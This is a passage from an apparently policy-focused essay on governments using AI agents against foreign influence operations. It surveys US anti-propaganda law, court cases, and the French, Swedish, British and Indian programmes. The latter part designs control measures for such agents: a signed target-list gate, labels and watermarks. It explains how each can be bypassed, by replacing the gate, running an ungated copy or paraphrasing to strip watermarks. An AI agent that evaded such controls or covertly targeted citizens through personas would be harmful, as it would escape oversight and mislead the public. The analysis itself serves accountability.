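Representatives Andrew Ogles and Byron Donalds introduced a House bill with the same title, H.R. 6695, on 12 December 2025. It went to the Foreign Affairs Committee, and the official record lists no later action.

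Representative Thomas Massie has tried several times to pass a stronger version. He offered an amendment to the annual defense bill in August 2025, but the Office of Rep. Thomas Massie says Speaker Mike Johnson blocked a vote on it. Massie introduced H.R. 5704 (2025) in October and submitted identical text as an amendment to a large spending bill in February 2026. According to the House Rules Committee's *Senate amendments to H.R. 7148* (2026), the committee allowed only a single motion to accept the Senate's changes, the House approved that procedure by 217 votes to 215, and Massie's amendment never came to a vote. The spending bill became law without it.

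Massie tried again in June with Representative Eli Crane, submitting an amendment on propaganda to the State Department's 2027 spending bill. The House Rules Committee's record, *H.R. 8595* (2026), shows that the committee let the House consider Massie's amendments on aid to Israel and Jordan but not the one on propaganda.

Unlike Lee's bill, Massie's amendment to H.R. 8595 would forbid the State Department and USAGM to spread information abroad through social media accounts, websites or podcasts other than their official platforms. This would outlaw State Department personas, whether a person or an AI agent ran them. It might also ban paid posts by the local influencers whom the cable directs embassies to recruit, since their accounts are not official platforms. The amendment would still allow an AI agent to reply under an embassy's name.

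Massie's amendment would reduce public scrutiny. Journalists and members of Congress could ask to examine the material, but the general public would have to wait 20 years and could then view it but not copy it. Lee's bill would also let research students and scholars examine the material, but Massie's amendment leaves them out. Excluding them is a poor way to restrain covert influence, since university researchers helped analyse the Pentagon-linked accounts in 2022. The amendment would also delete the clause that protects agencies when material meant for foreign audiences incidentally reaches Americans. Some lawyers read the old ban as applying only to intentional distribution, but if courts disagreed, an embassy could break the law by posting on X.

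None of these proposals would bind the military, the CIA, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. The best-documented American persona campaigns of recent years were military, so the bills would not address the most obvious danger. The bills are also about to lapse, because any that have not passed die when this Congress ends in January 2027. H.R. 5704 was still in committee in June 2026, according to WTFVote's *Repeal the Smith-Mundt Modernization Act of 2013*. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. The sponsors of the repeal bills are all Republicans, but the 2010 bill that proposed loosening the ban had 13 Democratic and ten Republican cosponsors, so party does not reliably predict what the new majority will do.

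### What a critic can do in court

With no statute to sue under, a critic would have to rely mainly on the First Amendment, and the first obstacle would be the government speech doctrine. Under that doctrine, the amendment limits what the government does to private speech but does not require the government to be neutral when it speaks for itself. The Supreme Court therefore let a Utah city choose the monuments for its own park in *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009). Likewise, an agency that openly tells a citizen he or she is wrong does not normally violate the Constitution.

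One justification for the government speech doctrine is that voters can punish officials for what the government says, but voters can't do this if they don't know who is speaking. The Supreme Court has nonetheless not made disclosure a condition of the doctrine. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), it treated a beef advertising campaign as government speech although the advertisements did not make the government's role clear. Justice David Souter objected in dissent that officials are not accountable for messages the public cannot trace to them. The case was about cattle producers who did not want to pay for the advertisements, so it does not settle whether a government may pose as a citizen in a political argument. A critic challenging that practice would have to persuade a court to distinguish it from *Johanns*.

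The legal position changes when officials use threats. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. Officials may criticise a speaker as harshly as they like, but they may not coerce others into punishing the speaker. A counter-influence agent that only argues with a campaigner therefore stays within this rule. If it writes to the campaigner's bank or employer and hints at trouble with a regulator, the campaigner has a much better case.

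Most critics would struggle to get a court to consider such arguments because they would first have to show standing, which means a real injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people objected that the US Army was collecting information on lawful political activity and that this discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that discouragement was not enough without a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. The ruling makes it hard for critics to show standing if they know only that an agency's agent has profiled people like them.

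The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) made it harder to show standing to sue the government when a private company suppresses the speech. Two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pushed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. Each plaintiff had to show that a particular official pressured a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's posts on that topic. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show that this was likely to happen again.

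Jill Hines, a health activist, had the strongest evidence of the five but still failed to establish standing. Facebook had started restricting her posts before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and those contacts had largely died down by the time she sued. The plaintiffs also argued that they were now censoring themselves, but the Court replied that people cannot create standing by harming themselves out of fear of something that may never happen. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that challenging "backdoor censorship just got a lot harder".

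The same lawsuit still produced a settlement in March 2026, under an administration that agreed with the plaintiffs about its predecessor's conduct. The *Consent Decree*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for ten years from threatening social media companies to make them suppress protected speech. Judge Terry Doughty approved it, according to Particle News, and the Louisiana Attorney General says it lets the state enforce the terms against the federal government.

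The decree protects only the plaintiffs' own posts on five named platforms, and only the parties can enforce it. They must give the agency at least 15 business days to fix a violation before going back to court, and the court can then order the removal or retraction of the offending statement but little else. The decree does not bind the State Department, the Pentagon or the FBI. It also expressly allows officials to call posts inaccurate, wrong or contrary to the administration's views, provided they don't attach a threat. A counter-influence agent disputes posts in this way without threatening anyone, so the plaintiffs could not use the decree to stop one.

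Hines and another plaintiff, the website owner Jim Hoft, had also sued academic researchers who studied disinformation. Masnick (2026), who is sharply critical of the plaintiffs, reports in *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* that Doughty dismissed the case after more than three years. The researchers' records contained 19 tickets about Hoft's website or its posts, and some recommended that platforms remove them. But none showed what a platform had done in response. In several cases the platform had replied that it was still reviewing the post, or that the post broke no rule. The dismissal seems right on the evidence, and it shows that a plaintiff needs records of what happened after a request as well as the request itself.

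Damages are also mostly unavailable. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. A critic of a federal programme can still ask for an injunction, but that depends on future harm, so the agency may avoid one by switching off the agent when the lawsuit arrives.

### India's fact-check unit

An Indian court stopped a government programme against misinformation before it could start work. In April 2023 India's government issued a rule on online information about the "business of the Central Government". Platforms had to make reasonable efforts not to host such information if an official fact-check unit identified it as "fake, false or misleading", according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*. Indian Masterminds reports that a platform that ignored the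 unit could lose its legal protection from liability for what its users post. The rule did not require a foreign link, so it covered anyone who wrote about the government, as domestic critics mainly do.

The comedian Kunal Kamra challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, along with the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines. The judges split in January 2024. On 20 March the government formally set up the fact-checking unit, and the Supreme Court halted it the next day, according to JURIST's *India Supreme Court halts government fact-checking unit amid free speech concerns* (2024). The High Court struck down the rule that September, finding that it violated the constitutional rights to equality and free speech.

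The government appealed. At a hearing in March 2026, the petitioners asked who would decide what was fake, and the government answered, "when we see it, we know it is fake", as The Wire reported. It also said it did not want to curb satire or criticism. The Supreme Court declined to suspend the Bombay ruling. The unit therefore can't operate while the appeal continues, according to the magazine association's statement in Moneylife's *Fact Check Unit Row* (2026).

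Kamra did not have to wait for the unit to flag a joke and then prove that a platform had removed it for that reason. This looks very different from *Murthy*, partly because India published its rule and attached a legal penalty for platforms, while the officials in *Murthy* worked through emails and meetings. American courts, too, sometimes hear challenges to a published law before anyone enforces it. A covert agent would leave an Indian critic with much the same problem as an American one, because there would be no published rule to challenge.

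The Bombay ruling also concerned the removal of speech. A ministry that wanted agents to argue with Kamra would need no power over platforms, because it could write the replies itself. India's case is good evidence that courts can stop officials from judging claims about their own government, but much weaker evidence on whether courts would stop them from arguing with critics.

### One reply to one citizen

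Suppose a Chinese-run network claims that an American base in the Philippines is poisoning the local water. A nurse in San Diego who has relatives near the base believes the claim and shares it. An American AI agent that officials deployed against the Chinese campaign then replies to the nurse.

If the State Department runs the agent through an embassy account, the reply is probably lawful. The Smith-Mundt rules let the department tell the public about its policies, and accidental exposure doesn't breach them. The nurse could object that a reply addressed to one American is not accidental exposure. That argument is strong if the agent was instructed to answer everyone who shared the claim and its operators knew that many of them were Americans. A single reply sent because the software misidentified the nurse as Filipino would prove very little about the department's purpose.

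A reply from a persona, such as a fictitious Manila schoolteacher, is harder to defend. The department could say that it invented the teacher for Filipino readers, but this message went to an American and hid its source. The yearly ban on covert propaganda fits this case best. Under it, a critic would not need to show that anyone wanted to influence American politics, although the department would argue that a mistaken reply during a foreign operation is not the kind of spending Congress meant to ban.

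If a military unit runs the schoolteacher persona, the Smith-Mundt rules do not apply. The Pentagon's own ban depends on a purpose within the United States, and the unit would say that its purpose was to protect a base in the Philippines. The covert action rule probably does not apply either, if the operation counts as a traditional military activity. The yearly ban remains, with the same argument over a mistaken reply. If the CIA runs the persona under a presidential finding, the question is whether anyone intended to influence American opinion, and the operation's target list will suggest that nobody did. If the FBI runs it, the yearly ban is the only one of the four laws that clearly applies, alongside the First Amendment.

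Intent is a weak legal test for an automated system. Officials break the law if they deliberately target Americans, but they have a defence if they only know that some targets will be American. An agency that never checks nationality has a stronger defence, because it can truthfully say that it did not know. The law would protect citizens better if an agency had to make reasonable nationality checks before its agent replied, and if a reply to an account of unknown nationality counted against the agency unless it had made those checks.

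In court, the nurse would have one advantage over Jill Hines, because the government's own agent wrote the reply, with no platform in between, and the agent's log could prove it. But the nurse would have to explain what harm the reply had done. Being contradicted is not an injury, and a court may treat giving up posting out of fear as self-inflicted harm. The claim would be much stronger if forty personas had hounded the nurse for a month, or if the log showed the nurse's account on a list for future replies.

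The nurse would also need a reason to suspect the government. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* began with public statements in which, they said, officials boasted of working with platforms, and they obtained internal records only after a judge ordered the government to hand them over. Officials would not boast about running a fictitious schoolteacher. If the reply came from an embassy account instead, the nurse could immediately complain to a member of Congress, who could ask the GAO for a legal decision or press for cuts to the programme's budget.

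## Mandates that limit agents to foreign operations

Under the propaganda bans, an agency can still argue afterwards about whether it meant to reach the nurse in San Diego. A mandate can settle more of this in advance, but only if its purpose, permitted acts, permitted targets and approving authority are all narrow, because officials under pressure will rely on whichever is loosest. One aim of the March 2026 cable, "countering hostile messaging", does not specify a target, and officials see most criticism of themselves as hostile.

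The closest existing models are mandates for offices staffed by people rather than AI agents. France and Sweden set out their offices' mandates in published law, while Britain ran a similar office without a statute.

### France's Viginum

A French decree of 13 July 2021 created Viginum, a service that watches for foreign digital interference. It belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, and had 56 staff at the end of 2024. Its main job is to detect operations and "characterise" them, which means gathering enough evidence to show that they fit a legal definition. Viginum (2025) lists the definition's four conditions:

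- the operation could harm the fundamental interests of the nation;
- its content is plainly inaccurate or misleading;
- somebody spreads it, or means to, on a massive scale, deliberately and by artificial or automated means;
- a foreign state or foreign non-state body is directly or indirectly involved.

An operation must meet all four conditions. A French citizen who spreads a false rumour does not meet the last, and usually does not meet the third either. The most worrying word is "indirectly", which an official could stretch to cover sympathisers as well as hired contractors.

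A second decree, in December 2021, limited the personal data that Viginum could collect. Staff could copy only public posts from platforms with more than five million visitors a month in France. A published list named all 16 platforms, from Facebook to the gaming forum Jeuxvideo.com. Staff could not collect posts from closed groups or private messages, or use facial recognition or voice identification, and they had to delete what they collected within four months. Limits like these protect critics before anyone has judged who is foreign, because an agent can't build a profile from posts that were never collected.

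The government has since loosened them. In early 2026 it merged the two decrees, dropped the five-million threshold and slightly lengthened the time Viginum may keep data. Nicolas Roche, who heads the General Secretariat, explained the changes to deputies at a closed hearing that April, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2026). He gave the fair reason that some operations start on very small platforms, but local campaigners also use small forums to talk to each other. The changes needed the consent of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, but not a vote in parliament. They also went through the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, which advises on decrees.

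In return, the government strengthened Viginum's ethics and scientific committee. At the end of 2024, its chair was a member of the Conseil d'État, and the other seven members included an ambassador, a computer scientist and journalists from Le Monde and Agence France-Presse. Not all the members were outsiders, as one was also deputy head of the interior ministry's cyber command. The committee receives all of Viginum's analysis notes, can make recommendations and publishes a yearly report. Roche said it now also supervises daily work, including data collection, and publishes an opinion on Viginum's own annual report. He did not mention any power to stop an operation.

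Viginum may detect and warn, but it does not argue with anyone. Its head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, told the deputies that once it has characterised an operation, "our work stops". Intelligence services then look for proof of who ordered it. The foreign ministry issues any reply, partly through French Response, an openly official account on X. Viginum also reports fake accounts to platforms, which check them against their own rules and decide whether to close them.

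At the same hearing, Bruno Fuchs, who chairs the foreign affairs committee, called French rebuttals "imperfect" and suggested that private actors might have to deliver them, since official accounts lack reach. He added that France had principles against copying others' methods. A private actor that delivered a government's rebuttal without disclosing the government's role would break those principles, and Viginum's mandate would not prevent it, because someone other than Viginum would be speaking.

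### Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in January 2022, has a broader mandate. Its governing ordinance, *Förordning med instruktion för Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar* (Svensk författningssamling, 2021), requires it to identify and analyse "undue information influence" and other misleading information directed at Sweden or Swedish interests, and to be able to support the response. The agency must also spread knowledge, run training and exercises, commission research and report important cases to the government without delay.

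The ordinance does not require a foreign source. A Swede who posts something misleading about the army could fall within "other misleading information", depending on how officials read "directed at Sweden". In practice the agency, Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar, seems to read the wording narrowly. Its head of communications told Psykologtidningen, the Swedish psychologists' magazine, that it focused on foreign powers' disinformation campaigns intended to harm Sweden. That is reassuring about the current staff, but their successors could drop a limit that exists only as practice. The agency's research plan already includes non-state actors among the possible sources of undue influence, without limiting them to foreign ones.

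The Swedish text is less clear about messages than the French division of labour. The agency may clearly address the public to teach people about influence campaigns, and "support the response" suggests that it helps others to answer. But the ordinance neither authorises the agency to post replies to individuals nor forbids it from doing so. An AI agent that posted labelled corrections could probably fit under "spread knowledge", but one that used personas would be harder to defend legally.

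Two clauses, however, restrict the agency. The first requires it to safeguard the open, democratic society and the free formation of opinion, which would give a court or an ombudsman grounds to object to a campaign of hidden replies. The second lets it help media companies only to the extent that they ask, so it has no authority to correct a newspaper uninvited. A similar consent rule would suit an AI agent well, but it is hard to see how to apply one to a public argument among thousands of people.

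The government can rewrite these tasks itself, as it did in October 2025. Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2021:936)* (2025) added a duty to take part in the authorities' joint work to protect elections. The duty is not sinister in itself, but the amendment added no foreign-source condition, and a government has the most to gain from a broad reading of "misleading" during an election.

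### The British unit and its critics

Ministers set up Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019, and it turned to Covid-19 the following year. It dealt with harmful false information whether or not anyone abroad was involved. In *Ministry of Truth* (2023), the campaign group Big Brother Watch used data access and freedom of information requests to show that the unit and sister teams in Whitehall had recorded comments by critics of pandemic policy, including the Conservative MP David Davis and the newspaper columnist Peter Hitchens. The Telegraph reported later that year that the unit's files also covered Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor who had questioned lockdowns. All three were commenting on their own government's policy under their own names.

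The government defended the unit by saying that it looked for trends in public posts and did not monitor individuals. It also said that the unit had not referred posts by the people The Telegraph named to social media companies, and that staff were not allowed to refer posts by journalists or members of parliament. The ban on referring those posts is a real safeguard, but it does not restrict whose posts officials may collect. The statement that the unit did not monitor individuals is true of its purpose but much less true of the result, because searching for posts that make a particular claim also finds the people who wrote them.

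The unit became the National Security Online Information Team in 2023. Its work went beyond foreign campaigns during the riots of August 2024, although the new name suggests a narrower job. Emails that the US House Judiciary Committee published in the summer of 2025 show that the team contacted TikTok about posts on the unrest, including the complaint that Britain had "two-tier" policing. There was good reason to watch for incitement that week, and false claims about the man who had murdered three girls in Southport helped to start the violence. But complaining that the police treat some groups more harshly than others is ordinary political opinion. The government has since continued to defend the team's role as protecting national security and public safety, which covers much more than foreign interference. The team can ask a platform to review a post but cannot order its removal.

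If British officials had given the same remit to an agent that could reply, it would have had reason to answer Heneghan.

### Three foreign-link tests

Officials can classify an account as foreign by its content (the post matches a hostile narrative), its connections (the speaker has foreign ties) or its conduct (the account uses a fake identity and coordinates with others). Most mandates implicitly mix these tests, even though the tests give very different results.

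Suppose a European government plans a radar station on its coast, and a network run from a hostile state spreads the false claim that the radar will give local children cancer. Five accounts oppose the station:

- an invented local mother, whom the network runs;
- a father who lives nearby, believes the claim and repeats it;
- a health charity that gets a fifth of its income from a foreign government's aid agency and wants a study of the radiation;
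- an engineer with the hostile state's passport, resident for ten years, who thinks the station is a waste of money;
- a protest campaign of 3,000 villagers who post the same slogan on the same evening, many from new accounts under nicknames.

Only the invented mother is a proper target.

| Account | Content | Connection | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented mother | Caught | Missed until somebody traces her operator | Caught, if the network's coordination is visible |
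| Father | Wrongly caught | Left alone | Left alone |
| Charity | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught if any foreign money counts | Left alone |
| Engineer | Wrongly caught if the "narrative" is opposition to the station | Wrongly caught | Left alone |
| Villagers | Wrongly caught if they mention health | Left alone, unless one foreign donor is enough | Left alone if officials apply both halves of the test |

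The content test does worst, and would do badly even with a perfect list of hostile claims. Brillant told the deputies that about 80% of the operations Viginum sees use true material for their own ends, and about 20% invent something. An agent that answered everyone whose posts matched that material would often contradict people who were right. It would also lose track of the network as soon as the operators switched to different claims.

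A test based on foreign connection sounds more objective, and French law has a careful version. A 2024 statute on foreign interference (Journal officiel, 2024) requires representatives of "foreign principals" to declare their activities. It defines these principals as foreign powers outside the European Union, organisations that such a power directs, controls or funds by more than half, and foreign political parties from outside the Union. The charity gets only one fifth of its funding from abroad, so it is not a foreign principal. The engineer acts for nobody and has nothing to declare. If the charity's foreign funding rose to 51%, it would become a foreign principal even if its message stayed the same, and the sensible response would be to make it disclose the money, not to send automated replies. The definition would not cover an operation run for a government inside the Union. It would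 also miss the invented mother for a while, because her operators have given her a local school and no foreign ties.

The conduct test, which Schroeder and colleagues favour, comes closest, although they warn that attackers will learn to imitate real grassroots movements. It can fail with the villagers because they are coordinated and, to a machine, a new account with a nickname looks much like a fake one. A mandate should distinguish a nickname, which hides a real person's name, from a persona, which presents an invented person. Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, so that its owner can object. Applying the same duty to a government's agent would help the villagers, but it would also tip off the network.

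An account's conduct alone still doesn't show that it is foreign. In 2024 Viginum detected 259 cases of inauthentic activity and linked 174 of them to foreign interference. The other 85, about a third, may have been domestic, commercial or unresolved. Even specialists can blur the distinction. Brillant told the hearing that his service had detected around 300 foreign operations that year, though he may have counted differently or had the total of 259 in mind. An agent authorised to answer "foreign interference" would need a way to identify which cases were foreign.

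A sound mandate would therefore require both the conduct and evidence that someone abroad pays for or directs it. That evidence can take time to gather. If Viginum already knows a network, it can link a new operation to it in six hours, but identifying a new network sometimes takes two and a half months. A government that wants to reply in real time could therefore use agents only against networks it has already identified. While it investigates a new one, it could still warn people that the accounts are fake without saying who runs them. The delay is probably justified, because the alternative is to treat unknown operators as foreign.

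This stricter test would still miss an influencer who uses a real name and takes secret payments from abroad, at least until somebody finds the payments. It would also miss open propaganda. Roche told the deputies that American accounts in the MAGA movement mostly don't count as interference because they don't hide, and an account with 60 million followers has no need to. Neither gap calls for an agent, because a finance investigator is better placed to find the payments and a minister can answer an open opponent under the minister's own name.

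The temptation to target domestic critics is harder to resist when a foreign operation has influenced them. Viginum found fake accounts tied to an Azerbaijani group that were posting about New Caledonia, a French Pacific territory with a strong independence movement. The posts got only a few dozen views, but Brillant thinks they probably hardened the positions of some independence leaders. Those leaders are domestic critics whose cause is much older than the accounts. If being influenced by a foreign operation were enough to make someone a target, the state could treat them as part of the Azerbaijani operation. COINTELPRO began to widen in the same way.

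### Who should hold the mandate

A ministry that runs a counter-influence agent has to judge its own critics. It is the obvious place for the agent because it knows the policy under attack, but a health department, for example, is a poor judge of whether its critics are sincere. The British unit sat in a department whose ministers belonged to the government that the unit's subjects were criticising.

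The military keeps secrets better and has better intelligence, but secrecy excludes most of the people who might object, and soldiers learn to see an audience as something to influence. The Pentagon's vaccine campaign and the Israeli army's fake citizens both came from units with a legitimate job. There is a case for military control of messages to enemy troops in wartime, but it's hard to extend it to a platform where the same message can reach voters.

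Ministers fund an arm's-length body but do not direct it from day to day. Sweden comes nearer to this than France. Its agency is a separate authority, and the Swedish constitution stops ministers from dictating how an authority decides an individual's case. A reply on social media, however, might not count as such a decision. Regeringen's *Inrättande av Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar* (2021), the government's order to set up the agency, also gave it a single head and no board. The ordinance adds an advisory council of up to ten members, with no power to block anything. The Justice Ministry issued the original ordinance but the Defence Ministry issued the 2025 amendment, so the agency has also moved closer to the armed forces.

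Viginum is part of the prime minister's services, and Roche openly acknowledged the difficulty this creates. During the 2026 municipal elections, he chaired the network of officials and regulators that met weekly to decide how to respond to interference. He told the deputies that he was a civil servant who protects the interests of the Republic, but also an appointee of the Council of Ministers. It was "still open" whether to keep that arrangement for the 2027 presidential election or copy the independent commission that supervises presidential campaigns. Paquette (2026), in *Ingérences étrangères*, reported in June that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu had decided to give Viginum more resources before that election.

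The hearing also showed why independence matters even without abuse. Arnaud Le Gall, a left-wing deputy, asked why officials had blamed Russia for an operation against one Paris candidate but had named nobody for operations against three candidates of the left. The newspaper Le Canard Enchaîné had pointed to Israeli companies. Le Gall suspected that governments find it easier to accuse enemies than friends. Roche replied that Viginum knew the Russian network well, whereas tracing a new one takes time and open sources don't always reveal who is behind a private firm. His explanation fits Brillant's figures and may be right, but it can't settle the suspicion because the government appoints him.

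The best arrangement is probably to divide the job between an independent body and a ministry. The independent body would decide whether an operation is foreign and would never write a message. The ministry would write the replies, under its own name, and only to accounts on that body's list. France already separates detection from reply, but both halves answer to the same government. The process would be slower, and the independent body would depend on intelligence services for proof. Voters couldn't remove its members, who could also share the government's assumptions without being told to. But a minister who wanted to use the agent on critics would need the cooperation of people with no stake in the argument.

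### Target limits in the agent's software

Developers can build such a list into the system. The weakest place to put it is in the model's instructions, as a sentence such as "do not reply to citizens". The model would have to guess from posts who is a citizen, and anyone with access could delete the sentence.

A firmer design keeps the passwords for the official accounts away from the model. The agent drafts a reply and passes it to a separate program, a gate like the controller in the *IO Factory* simulator. The gate publishes it only if the recipient is on a current list of approved targets. The arm's-length body signs the list digitally with a secret key that only it holds, and changing even one name invalidates the signature. Each entry expires after, say, 30 days. Accounts of unknown origin aren't on the list, so they get no reply.

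A list of approved targets avoids two problems with a list of people whom the agent must never answer. Some officials would prefer the second kind, which would name people such as members of parliament and journalists, much like the British rule on referrals. It would protect well-known critics but leave out others, such as the villagers. To cover everyone, it would have to name every critic in the country, and a government should not hold such a database.

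Like the simulator's controller, the gate can't detect a wrong entry, and it stops only people who can't bypass it. A system administrator could replace it with one that accepts a different key. The contractor could run a second copy of the agent without the gate, through accounts unknown to the arm's-length body. If the ministry has the signing key, even if only for emergencies, it controls the mandate.

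So the power to change the software needs the same protection as the power to change the law. When France dropped its five-million threshold, the government had to get the CNIL's consent and publish the new decree, and deputies could ask Roche about it. If the threshold had been only a software setting, a technician could have removed it in a minute without anyone outside the agency knowing. A mandate can prevent this by requiring the independent body to approve every change to the gate, the list format or the key. It can also make any reply sent through an unapproved version unlawful in itself, whoever received it, so that a critic would not have to prove what the minister intended.

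## Labelling the agents' messages

A signed target list protects critics only as long as insiders stick to it, and labelling the agents' messages helps people outside the government check whether they do. If every message an agent posts carries the state's name, the father who opposed the radar station knows that a ministry, not a neighbour, has contradicted him. He can complain to his deputy, a journalist can count how many other residents got the same treatment, and the opposition can ask the minister to explain.

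This works only if the label identifies the speaker. Many labelling proposals instead cover whether a machine wrote the text. The father would learn almost nothing about who was arguing with him from an "AI-generated" label, because the post could come from a ministry, a company or a teenager. Putting "Ministry of Defence" on the post would restrain the ministry even if a civil servant had written every word. An agent's messages should carry both labels, but critics need the ministry's name far more.

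### Three kinds of mark

| Mark | How the agency applies it | Who can check it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Puts its name on the account and in the post | Any reader | Somebody crops a screenshot or copies only the words |
| Signed provenance data | Attaches a digital signature to the message | Anyone with the agency's public key and suitable software | A platform strips the data, or somebody pastes the text elsewhere |
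| Statistical watermark | Biases the model's choice of words | Whoever holds the secret key | Somebody paraphrases or translates the text, or the agency uses an unmarked model |

A visible label is the only one of these that an ordinary reader will notice. It is also easy to forge, since anyone can type a ministry's name under a message the ministry never sent.

Signed provenance data solves the forgery problem with the same kind of digital signature as the target list. The agency's software computes a short fingerprint of the message and signs it, and a reader's software recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature against the agency's public key. C2PA, an industry standard for recording where images and videos come from, relies on such signatures. A valid signature is strong evidence that the agency issued a message, but the agency may still have issued a message that lacks one,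 because the signature is lost when someone copies and pastes the text.

A watermark survives copying because it lies in the words themselves. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a well-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token, a program uses a secret key and the previous token to sort the vocabulary into a "green" part and the rest, then nudges the model towards green tokens. People who write without the key use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. A detector that has the key counts them and computes

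*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)),

where *T* is the number of tokens, *g* the number of green ones and *γ* the green share of the vocabulary. The score *z* measures how far the count exceeds chance, in standard deviations.

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text with 140 green tokens scores 5.7. Fewer than one human text in ten million would score that high by chance. But a counter-influence agent mostly writes short replies, and a 30-token reply with the same proportion of green tokens scores only 2.2. Roughly one human reply in 50 would match that, so a test that used 2.2 as its threshold would wrongly attribute about 21,000 of a million citizens' replies to the government. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people could discredit real users by falsely accusing them of being bots, and a weak watermark test would make such accusations easier. Pooling replies from the same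 account makes the test much stronger. Forty such replies contain 1,200 tokens and score almost 14, although stock phrases that recur across them would make the evidence somewhat weaker than that score implies.

Rewording weakens the watermark. If someone edits the 200-token text until half its tokens are green only as often as chance predicts, the green count falls to about 120 and the score to 2.8. But an agency could avoid the watermark without editing anything, by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers and leaving out the watermarking step.

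Someone also has to hold the watermark's key, preferably an independent body. If only the agency has it, a critic must ask the agency whether it wrote the message. If the agency publishes the key, everyone can check messages, but forgers can imitate the watermark and operators can learn to remove it. Each agency's messages should also have their own key, since a supplier's general watermark would identify the model and not the customer. The watermarking that Schroeder and colleagues make a condition of deployment is therefore a useful backup for the visible label but a poor substitute for it.

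### What an AI label costs in persuasion

Officials will accept labels more readily if labelled messages still work. The hope that AI could talk people out of false beliefs comes largely from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a language model then argued against it over three rounds. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

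A follow-up tested whether the effect depended on who people thought they were talking to (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*). The researchers told some of the 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

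The same seems to be true of single messages. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the third who wrote it. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

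Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label increased this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). At the low end of that interval, an AI label would reduce a message's effect by less than a fifth. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered the effect by 1.04 points (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference was statistically significant. People had taken the labels in, since 94.6% of the AI group and 89.3% of the human group believed what they were told about the author.

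Older participants were an exception, as the AI label lowered the effect among them by 3.13 points compared with the human label. The researchers also chose issues on which few people had firm opinions, and used factual messages that relied on evidence and expert support. They expect that a penalty could appear if AI messages become more personal and more like human writing. An agent that argues about a military base in the tone of an irritated neighbour would be a much harsher test of the label.

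The result suggests that a government can label messages as AI-written without making them less persuasive, so it has little excuse for leaving the label off. But if readers are equally persuaded with and without the label, it doesn't protect them much.

Larger experiments have tested what makes AI persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by as much as 27%. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Kronfeld and colleagues cite this trade-off. They also cite a 2025 study by Havin and colleagues, in which AI shifted people's opinions in natural conversations even though they knew they were talking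 to an AI.

An agency could therefore label every message honestly and still tune its agent in ways that mislead people. Kronfeld and colleagues' experiments show how to strengthen a message, but not how much persuasiveness it would lose if the agency signed it. They also found some narratives harder to answer than others. Their refined messages scored higher for persuasiveness against claims of Ukrainian wrongdoing and war profiteering than against claims about NATO's broken promises. If a labelled reply fails, an agency may blame the label when the reply failed because of the narrative it was answering.

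### A government's name is a different treatment

Gallegos and colleagues compared an AI author with a human expert, neither of whom had an obvious stake in whether colleges pay athletes. Readers know that a government defending its own radar station has a stake, so naming the government as the source could make a message far less persuasive than labelling it "AI" would.

Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation*, studied the notice with which YouTube identifies the Russian channel RT as state-funded. The notice could reduce the effect of election misinformation from RT, but only when it was prominent enough for viewers to notice. Americans' reactions to a label naming the Russian government are weak evidence of how they would react to one naming their own. A more relevant experiment would show people in one country the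 same reply with no author named, with an AI label and with their own government's name, and would report results separately for those who distrust the government. Without such an experiment, we can't estimate how much the label that best protects critics would weaken the messages' effect.

Labelling probably weakens a message most among the people a foreign campaign has already won over. In *Influenceur "French Response"*, which discusses the French government's account, the left-wing French deputy Aurélien Saintoul doubts that a tool of the state can convince people who no longer trust public institutions. Some evidence points the other way, since the two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data on the 2022 Pentagon-linked network were openly military. If readers do discount a message once they know that a ministry wrote it, they are using information they were entitled to have.

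### French Response

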